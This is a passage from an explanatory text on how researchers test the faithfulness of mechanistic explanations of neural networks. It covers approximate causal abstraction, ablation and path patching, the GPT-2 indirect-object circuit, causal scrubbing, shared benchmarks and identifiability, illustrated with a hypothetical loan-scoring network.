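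Their example shows why the choice of statistic matters. A low-level model adds any two whole numbers, while a high-level model adds only multiples of 10. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. The models agree on 14 + 23, because 37 rounds down to 30 and 10 + 20 is also 30. They disagree on 17 + 25, because 42 rounds down to 40 but 10 + 20 is 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5, even though no single error is 4.5.

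Beckers and colleagues use the largest error instead of the average:

d(N, H) = max over inputs and interventions of distance( τ(run(N, i)), run(H, ω(i)) )

The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if d is at most α. In the addition example, the smallest α that works is 10. Exact abstraction is the special case where d is zero.

A worst-case bound supports conclusions about individual cases. Suppose the loan formula is never more than 0.05 away from the network's score. An applicant who scores −0.1 on the formula must then score between −0.15 and −0.05 on the network, so the network refuses the loan. An applicant who scores 0.03 on the formula could score anywhere from −0.02 to 0.08 on the network, which could therefore either grant or refuse the loan. If 0.05 were only the average error, the first decision would be uncertain too.

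The drawback is that one absurd intervention can determine the result. Setting a room's temperature to 70°F normally means warming the air fairly evenly. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the same average, but a useful theory of room temperature does not have to cover that case. Beckers and colleagues accept that excluding rare boundary cases is often the whole point of an abstraction, so they also define probabilistic versions. One averages the error over inputs and then takes the worst intervention. Another uses the probability of an error of at least β, for people who worry about serious mistakes but not small ones. A third weights the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention by their likelihood, so the superheated corner has almost no effect.

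A worst-case measure is also uninformative when outputs can only match or not match, because one failure in 10,000 interventions gives the same result as 10,000 failures. Establishing the worst case also requires a mathematical proof, unless there are few enough inputs to try them all.

Both definitions depend on what the distance measures. Beckers and colleagues imagine a model with five variables, including gender and height. A researcher with no interest in gender can give it a weight of zero, so that wrong predictions about gender add nothing to the distance. If the bank's auditors gave the neighbourhood estimate a weight of zero, an explanation could get that estimate badly wrong and still count as exact.

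### 97% agreement with a 25% blind spot

Suppose auditors test the loan explanation with 10,000 interventions, and it matches the network on 9,700 of them. All 300 failures are among the 400 interventions that involve a self-employed applicant.

| Interventions | Number | Agreements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a self-employed applicant | 9,600 | 9,600 | 100% |
| With a self-employed applicant | 400 | 100 | 25% |
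| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

The explanation is perfect for most applicants, but it correctly predicts only 25% of decisions for the self-employed. Since each decision is either yes or no, a coin toss would be right about half the time.

An explanation whose 300 failures were spread evenly would also score 97%, but it would be right on about 388 of the 400 interventions that involve the self-employed. Both explanations have the same average and the same worst case, because each fails at least once. To tell them apart, the auditors have to either report accuracy separately for each kind of input, which requires them to suspect that self-employment matters, or collect the failures and look for something they have in common.

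The 97% also holds only for this mix of applicants. If a share p of the interventions involves the self-employed, the accuracy is 1 − 0.75p, which is 97% when p is 4%. If the bank starts advertising to freelancers and the share rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 70%, although neither the network nor the explanation has changed. Someone who picks only self-employed applicants can push it down to 25%.

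Small tests can easily miss the problem. A researcher who tried 20 of these interventions at random would see no failures about 54% of the time. Swaps also make a rare kind of input look more common than it is, because each swap uses two inputs. If two of 100 applicants are self-employed, at least one of them appears in 396 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of base and source.

### How GPT-2 small adds three numbers

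Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied a trained network in which agreement was only partial. They further trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes (1,000 possible inputs). They then asked how much of the addition the network had done by each layer.

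When a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, a layer that has not yet added anything should represent each number separately. A layer that is partway through should represent the sum of two of them (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z) and the remaining number, and a layer that has finished should represent only the total. Pîslar and colleagues wrote a small algorithm for each possibility, each with a single intermediate variable, and used distributed alignment search to look for that variable in the activations.

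Up to layer 4, the search could find X, Y and Z separately. At layer 11, it could find only the total. Between those layers, every algorithm with nontrivial intermediate steps correctly predicted the effects of some swaps but not others, and the results changed gradually from layer to layer. The best of these algorithms were the one that adds X and Y first and the one that keeps Z separate. Pîslar and colleagues think these two did best because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes Y it has access to X but not yet to Z.

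The algorithm with the total as its variable had a perfect IIA at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. Swapping all three numbers together has the same effect on the output as swapping their total, so the perfect score shows only that the chosen part of the layer carries enough information to determine the answer, not that the network has added any of the numbers. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model because it leaves the network a black box.

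Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right, or could be completely misleading, if 70% of swaps succeed in a middle layer. Earlier work avoided this question by looking for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm was perfect. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, because one failed swap counts as total failure. They conclude that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs. No single algorithm fits because each describes one stage of the computation, and the network reaches that stage at different layers for different inputs.

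They therefore combine algorithms and assign each input to one of them. To illustrate the idea, they imagine a network that adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. In the experiment, a search procedure chooses the groups:

1. For each algorithm, test swaps in both directions between every two inputs.
2. Set a threshold for faithfulness, such as 95% agreement.
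3. For each algorithm, collect as many inputs as possible while the agreement among them stays at or above the threshold.
4. Give the algorithm with the largest collection those inputs, and repeat the process with the inputs that remain.
5. When no algorithm can take any more inputs, leave the rest to the trivial model.

The strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs it explains without resorting to the trivial model. There is a tradeoff between strength and faithfulness. Leaving every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Full strength comes from assigning every input to one informative algorithm, which produces many errors in the middle layers. The procedure in effect reduces error by explaining fewer inputs. In the loan case with 100 applicants, leaving the two self-employed applicants unexplained would raise faithfulness from 97% to 100% and reduce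 strength from 100% to 98%.

When Pîslar and colleagues required faithfulness of at least 90%, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single algorithm at layer 7 of the addition network. This advantage disappeared when they required only 80%. They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, when they required perfect faithfulness, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

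Some of this improvement comes from the procedure itself, which starts with the largest set of inputs that any one algorithm can account for and only adds to it. At a given threshold, a combination can therefore hardly do worse than its best member. The procedure also measures agreement only between inputs in the same group, so it does not test swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. The inputs in a group also need not have anything recognisable in common. A list of 400 inputs for which an algorithm happens to work is much less of an explanation than a rule such as "the network adds X and Y first when X is small", which would be a discovery about the network and would predict what it does with new inputs.

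### Whether a partly false explanation can explain

Even after measuring an explanation's faults, we must still decide whether it is worth having. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a faulty explanation is not worth having for important decisions. Rudin reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the black box and make it unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, she argues, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users who do not know when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

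Rudin recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, so that the model is its own explanation. She denies that such models are necessarily less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. She reports that a model with three rules, about age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data made a much bigger difference. In the loan case, she would advise replacing the network with the formula.

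This is good advice where people can follow it, and they probably can for loans. Most of Rudin's evidence concerns structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or income. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep learning has greatly improved performance. It is presumably also harder to define for general-purpose language models.

Rudin's claim that an explanation must be wrong is less convincing, because it treats omission as error. The rule "add the two numbers and their absolute difference, then halve the total" describes the small maximum-finding network correctly under every swap, though it doesn't mention that two separate neurons carry the difference. Rudin could rightly reply that, for a network with one simple task, anyone who has such a rule may as well run it instead of the network. But a mechanistic explanation of a language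 model usually covers a single behaviour, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and could not replace the model even if it were perfect.

The explanations that Rudin attacks are also separate models that imitate a black box's outputs, and she shows how misleading these can be. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an imitation that uses race can match the predictions well. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Changing a person's recorded race but not their age or criminal history could expose the mistake, because the imitation's prediction would change while the prediction of a model that never reads race would not. Researchers also test mechanistic explanations by intervening inside the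 network, so her objection applies less to them, though it can still apply.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that the purpose of explaining a black box is to help people understand it, and that an explanation can do this without being perfectly faithful or using a similar algorithm. Scientists understand the world partly through idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as frictionless collisions. He uses this point to answer critics who call such explanations rationalisations, like the reasons a person makes up after the fact. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, likewise argues that, when things go well, the explanation is an idealised representation of the black box that lets people understand why it made a particular decision.

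Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the algorithm that the network uses, so it cannot accept all of Fleisher's argument, but it can accept distortion in the description of that algorithm. In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that a model of the brain can leave out much of the biology and still describe a mechanism, provided that it is detailed enough to run and that researchers map it onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Since no two brains match perfectly, how well they do match suggests a less arbitrary cutoff. For neural networks, the equivalent might be how well two networks match after separate training on the same task.

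Some idealisations are harmful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has never required strict truth, but asks which distortions are permissible. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. RIVM later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. *SIDEs* points out that the problem cannot simply be that the simplification was false, because the ideal gas law is also false yet acceptable.

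The nitrogen model, by contrast, distorted what people wanted to learn from it, which was how much each source contributed. An explanation of the loan network could have the same fault. Suppose it gives every applicant the average neighbourhood estimate, 0.05, so that the score becomes 0.5 − debt/income. If most neighbourhoods are close to average, this formula matches most of the network's decisions, and the bank could use it to forecast how many loans it will make. But under this formula, the applicant the network refused would score 0.1 and get the loan. An auditor looking for discrimination would learn nothing from this explanation, because it leaves out the only variable that could reveal discrimination.

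*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a narrower defence. Oh admits that the technical evidence against post-hoc methods is considerable. Researchers have proved that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful takes an impractical amount of computation. Others have shown that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a network's behaviour. But Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a network predicts heart disease from eye scans, and an imperfect explanation highlights the width of certain blood vessels. Doctors can then measure those vessels in new patients. If vessel width does turn out to be linked to heart disease, they have learned something about the disease, even if the explanation was wrong about the network.

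The defence works because evidence from outside the network corrects the explanation's mistakes. Oh limits the defence to models that make predictions for science, excludes generative models, and accepts that explanations of a model's own behaviour may have to meet a stricter standard of truth. The defence therefore gives little support to a bank or regulator deciding whether to trust the network itself.

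To follow Rudin's advice in a particular case, someone has to build an interpretable model that does the job about as well as the network. Those who prefer to keep the network there and explain it have to find where the explanation is wrong and show that these errors do not change the answer to the question people are asking. A high average is not enough to show this, because when a self-employed applicant asks why the bank refused her, the relevant figure is the 25%, not the 97%.

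## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the effect matches the prediction. The tests differ in what researchers replace, what they replace it with, and what they compare afterwards. These choices can change the score substantially. The best-known circuit in a language model scores 87% on one version of a test and over 100% on another.

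### Ablation

Researchers can test whether a circuit performs a task by ablating the circuit or by ablating everything else. The network should fail at the task without the circuit and do about as well as before with only the circuit. If either prediction is wrong, the circuit does not perform the task or is only part of what performs it.

An ablated component still has to output something. There are four common replacements:

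- *Zero ablation* sets the component's activations to zero.
- *Noise ablation* uses the activations that result when researchers add random noise to the network's representation of the input.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's activation on one other input.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, avoid zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that both zeros and noise can push a network well outside its normal range. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference input stops just before a name, these methods keep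 the information that a name comes next and remove only the information about which name.

The choice of ablation method can decide the result even in the loan case, where mean ablation of the neighbourhood estimate turned the refusal into an approval. Zero ablation also leads to approval, because an estimate of zero means that everybody in the neighbourhood repays, which raises the score to 0.2. But resampling from an applicant whose estimate is 0.12 gives a score of −0.04, and the bank still refuses the loan. A researcher could therefore report that the estimate explains the refusal or that it doesn't, depending on the method used.

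### Activation patching and path patching

Resample ablation is the same operation as activation patching, or an interchange intervention on the network. In circuit research, the two inputs are usually a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one, which is similar but has a different right answer or none. Researchers can run the clean prompt and insert corrupted activations to destroy the behaviour, or run the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations to restore it. A common score for restoration is

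recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer. A recovery of 0 counts against the claim that the patched components carry the relevant information, and a recovery of 1 supports it.

Running the clean prompt and corrupting every connection outside a circuit is a stricter test than restoring the circuit's clean activations, because it lets information travel only through the circuit. As Miller and colleagues point out, information from restored activations can travel onward through parts of the network outside the circuit.

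Patching a component also changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests one connection at a time:

1. Run the network on an original input and on a second input, and record the activations.
2. Choose an attention head and the later components that it supposedly influences.
3. Run the original input again, but give those later components the head's activation from the second input. Hold the other heads in between at their original values, so that the change cannot reach the later components through them.
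4. Recompute everything after those components and compare the output with the original.

If the output barely changes, the supposed connection does not matter for the task.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these methods on GPT-2 small to explain how it completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's before the model converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

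They proposed that the model finds the names, eliminates the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to make later heads pay less attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including those in four supporting classes. It makes up 1.1% of the total when each head is counted separately at each position in the text.

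One of the three tests the researchers applied to the circuit was *faithfulness*, which requires the circuit to perform as well as the whole model. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar the same but left no name as the right answer. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

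A circuit can pass this test and still omit much of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. Each would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentioned only one would be wrong about what happens when that one breaks. Similarly, when the researchers ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

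*Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For a set K of heads in the circuit C of model M, the researchers calculated

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the value as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (That this matches the faithfulness score is a coincidence.) The circuit fails the completeness test.

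*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to ablate first, so that ablating this head as well would change the result. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, some by barely more.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the negative heads (which lower the score of the right name), differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit Wang and colleagues preferred. Random sets were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the more thorough search.

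The explanation led to a successful prediction. Because the circuit relies on detecting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should mislead the model. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned her again, the model preferred the wrong answer 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. But the circuit includes only attention heads. The tests left running the model's other main components, the layers of neurons known as MLPs, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

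### Causal scrubbing

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test a whole explanation at once. An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only those changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. Erik Jenner and colleagues describe the procedure in a comparison of testing methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In outline, researchers:

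1. Split the network into separate paths from input to output, copying any component that lies on several paths, so that each path can receive a different input.
2. Pick an input and calculate the explanation's variables for it.
3. Replace each component that matches a variable with its activation on another input that gives the variable the same value. Replace the components that the explanation omits with their activations on any input.
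4. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the network's average output before and after the replacements.

If the averages differ, the explanation is wrong. In the loan case, an applicant with debts of 12,000 and an income of 30,000 has the same debt-to-income ratio as one with debts of 20,000 and an income of 50,000. Swapping the activations that carry the ratio should not change either score. If it does, those activations carry something else that the network uses, such as the size of the debt.

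Because causal scrubbing compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. This happens with hypothesis A, the false claim that the hidden units h₁ and h₂ of the small maximum-finding network record only which number is larger. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing allows any replacement of h₁ and h₂ that preserves the comparison. Replacing their values on (3, 1) with those on (2, 1) lowers the output from 3 to 2.5, and the reverse replacement raises it from 2 to 2.5. Across the nine inputs made from 1, 2 and 3, more than half of the replacements give the wrong output, but hypothesis A still passes perfectly because the average output is 22/9 both before and after.

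Researchers usually average the network's loss, a measure of its error, rather than its output. This would reveal the flaw in hypothesis A, because the network makes no errors before the replacements and many afterwards. But if a network already makes mistakes, the average can hide new ones when other replacements correct some of the old ones.

### Why different tests accept different explanations

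Jenner and colleagues also discuss locally consistent abstraction, a method Jenner had developed. It uses an explicit translation from the network's activations to the explanation's variables, which researchers can learn from data. The method checks each step of the explanation separately. Given correctly translated inputs, a step should produce the translation of the network's next activations.

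| Test | What researchers replace | What they compare | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation outside a circuit | Everything the circuit omits | Performance before and after | Performance changes |
| Interchange intervention | A variable, in both network and explanation | The two outputs | The outputs differ |
| Causal scrubbing | Anything that should make no difference | Average outputs before and after | The averages differ |
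| Locally consistent abstraction | Nothing, or the inputs to one step | Values immediately after that step | The translated values differ |

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test only the output, so an explanation can pass even if some of its internal steps are invented. For example, an explanation of the loan network might include a neuron that checks whether the applicant's income is a round number, with no later step using the result. If the real neuron has no effect on decisions, swapping its activation changes neither the network's output nor the explanation's, so the invented step passes whatever the neuron computes. Locally consistent abstraction would reject the step unless the neuron's activations carried that information.

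Locally consistent abstraction has different weaknesses. If a network averages the results of two copies of a circuit, an explanation that mentions only one copy can pass, because it describes each step of that copy correctly. An interchange intervention would reveal the omission, since swapping a value in one copy moves the output only part of the way to what the explanation predicts. The local test also misses small errors that build up over many steps. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and an explanation that does the same calculation with less precise numbers. The error at each step is small, but after enough steps the explanation's final positions are completely different from the network's.

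Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient in a way that the other tests are not. An explanation in which every component copies all its inputs forward always passes, because under that explanation all the information matters and researchers may not replace any of it. But splitting the network into paths lets causal scrubbing mix more inputs than an ordinary swap can, so it sometimes finds failures the other tests miss. Its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

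An explanation that satisfies the full condition for causal abstraction also passes the interchange and local tests. Jenner and colleagues think passing any one of the practical tests probably doesn't guarantee passing another. They are not sure researchers should always demand the strictest combination, because nobody knows how much the extra strictness helps an explanation hold up on new kinds of input.

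### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues identified six choices researchers make when testing a circuit: the size of the units, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement value, the positions in the text, the direction of patching, and whether to patch the circuit or the rest of the network. Among seven earlier studies, no two made the same set of choices.

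They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Its score was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only at those the circuit leaves out. The score was much higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Ablating connections at specific positions, the method closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

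The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated scores for individual prompts and found some in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

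Miller and colleagues also studied tiny networks that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the algorithm was known. One of them outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, which makes the connection seem essential, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, which makes the connection seem irrelevant. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues had tested whether three automatic methods could recover a "true" circuit. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the true circuit assumed zero ablation, and none of the methods recovered it fully. After Miller and colleagues matched the true circuit to the type of ablation used in the search and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered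 it perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Testing a circuit that both decides that a name comes next and chooses the right one calls for zero ablation, while testing a circuit that only chooses between names calls for mean ablation. This seems right, but it does not justify every discrepancy, because the score also rises with the number of sentences in the average, which the task does not determine.

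### A shared benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when each study chooses its own inputs and replacement activations. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore fixes both in advance. It covers four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each input is paired with a fixed second input that supplies the replacement activations, and final scores come from a private test set.

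The circuit part of the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with everything ablated. This sets the score of a circuit with nothing in it to 0, which the percentage used by Wang and colleagues does not. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate two summaries. One is the area under the curve of f, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the model, including where the model works against itself. It is the better measure of an explanation, and 0 is perfect.

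| Task, with Llama 3.1 | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The best methods do far better than chance, but they do worse on more realistic tasks. The most successful method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of patching every connection. A method that selects connections without any intervention did worse than random on the indirect-object task in two of the four models. These scores barely reflect performance on very small circuits, because the area is measured along the share of connections included, and circuits with less than 1% of the connections therefore determine only about 1% of the score. In another model, trained to contain a known circuit,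 the best method scored 0.81 at identifying the right connections, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

The other part of the benchmark uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to test whether methods can find a given variable. One variable is the carried 1 in addition. If the network adds 17 and 25 but receives the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, it should output 32 instead of 42. The highest accuracy at any layer was 65% for Llama and 44% for Gemma 2, although the test used only sums that the models got right. Methods did better on science questions, where distributed alignment search found the position of the right answer with up to 88% accuracy in Gemma. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many learned features, did no better than using individual neurons.

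### Testing the steps inside

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2025, object to tests that look only at outputs. They require translations in both directions, from activations to the explanation's values and back, and set four conditions:

1. *Prefix equivalence*: if the explanation runs from the input up to any step, its result matches the network's translated activations there.
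2. *Component equivalence*: if a single step starts from the network's own translated activations, its result matches the activations that follow.
3. *Prefix replaceability*: if researchers replace the first part of the network with the explanation's version, the final output stays the same.
4. *Component replaceability*: the output also stays the same if they replace only a single step.

Each condition may fail on at most a share ε of inputs, and researchers estimate the failure rate from a test set. Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

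Palumbo and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether ten simple logical conditions on five true-or-false variables can all hold at once. It was right 99.76% of the time. They found that its first block collects the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second block then check different combinations of true and false. They described these neurons in two ways, one using decision trees, which can express any combination. The other is simpler and assumes that each neuron responds whenever any combination on its list satisfies all the conditions.

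| Error rate | Decision trees | Simpler description |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the 34 neurons | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Final answer | 1.28% | 0.29% |

An output test would favour the simpler description, which is much worse at predicting what the neurons do.

Whether an explanation meets the conditions still depends on when two internal states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of a network that does addition on a 113-hour clock. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but it failed on every input when they compared the values of one component rounded to one decimal place. They acknowledge that grouping states by their effects makes the internal checks less informative.

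Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures of faithfulness. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a microprocessor and a small compiled transformer, and then broke the explanations or the systems. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the fault in two of six further experiments with subtle faults.

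Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It averages the difference between the explanation's values and the network's translated values over many interventions, while randomly changing the parts that the explanation leaves out. Without those random changes, it missed two. This is good evidence that researchers should change the omitted parts, but the same team designed the measure and the faults. The systems also came with correct translations built by hand, which nobody has for a large language model. The team acknowledges that the measure cannot rule out a translation contrived to make a bad explanation pass.

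### How many interventions are enough

Rare errors take many interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues had the compiled transformer sort lists of different lengths, and tested an explanation that failed only when the first item was the smallest. With ten items, this happens one time in ten. Detecting the fault reliably took about 2.5 times as many interventions as there were items in the list. The size of the network made little difference. In the loan example, where the explanation fails on 3% of interventions, auditors would need about 100 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

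A score from a limited number of interventions also needs a margin of error, which most studies do not report. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

after n interventions, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, 5,000 interventions give a margin of 0.019. But this holds only if researchers fix n in advance, and in practice they often look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses margins that remain valid however often researchers look. The simplest version widens the margin for 5,000 interventions to 0.046. A better version narrows it when the scores vary little, and in his experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions to establish the same claim. The method also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures, then reweights the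 results so that the score still describes the original mix.

Researchers first have to state which inputs and interventions a faithfulness score covers. Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and tested the result by swapping units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version matched the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to establish a score of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, the same version matched only 68.9% of the time. The score also depended on how agreement was measured. In one comparison under heavy swapping, counting matching answers gave 0.674 and comparing probabilities gave 0.578, a difference too large to be due to chance.

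Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by restoring clean activations during a corrupted run. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour, with a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. Three name mover heads recovered 96.4%, but earlier heads have presumably done most of the computation by the time information reaches them, so this result does not mean that three heads explain the task better than the 26 that scored 87%. The margin shows how precisely the score is known, but not whether the test was the right one.

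### What to ask about a reported score

A faithfulness score is evidence only about the kind of inputs it was measured on. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit is an average over sentences from 15 templates in which the model almost always prefers the right name, so it doesn't show how faithful the circuit is on other sentences or when the model makes mistakes. The spread across individual inputs and the number of interventions also help in judging a score.

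Interpreting the score also requires knowing what the researchers replaced and with what values. For that circuit, they replaced heads but not MLPs, using averages from sentences with the same grammar. The score therefore covers how heads choose between names, but not how the model knows that a name comes next.

The choice of output measure matters because a logit difference compares only two words. GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of 49%, but a circuit with the same logit difference could give both names almost no probability. If an explanation describes internal steps, a test should also compare those steps with the network's.

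A faithfulness score should be compared with a baseline, such as the score of a random circuit, an empty circuit or a simpler alternative. A simpler alternative to the indirect-object circuit matched the full model more closely than that circuit did.

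## Whether there is only one faithful explanation

Two conflicting explanations of how a network works can pass the same test. Statisticians have a similar problem with quantities they cannot observe directly, and they call such a quantity identifiable if enough data of the right kind would leave only one possible value. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence rules out all conflicting explanations.

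*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this analogy into a definition. Researchers first choose the questions that an explanation has to answer, such as what the network outputs after a given swap. They also choose which explanations to consider and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

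where D measures the difference between the answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If the questions are swaps and D is 0 for matching outputs and 1 otherwise, then 1 − L(e) is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Sampling more swaps gives a more precise estimate of L(e), but it cannot separate two explanations whose true errors are equal.

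### Compatible and conflicting explanations

Having several explanations is often harmless. One explanation of the loan network could have a single intermediate variable, the total deduction debt/income + 2n, while another has debt/income and the neighbourhood estimate n as separate variables. Both can be right, because the two variables determine the total. The second explanation describes the same computation in more detail.

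*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives a small example of conflicting explanations. A network receives x, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals x. One explanation is that only A produces the output, and another is that only B does. To test the first, researchers set B to zero, and the output still equals x. The second passes the same test with A set to zero. The explanation that includes both units also passes.

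A preference for simple explanations makes matters worse here. It rules out the correct circuit, which includes both units, and gives no reason to choose between the two wrong ones, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Other interventions refute both explanations. If x is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer them all correctly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

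### Counting the explanations of a small network

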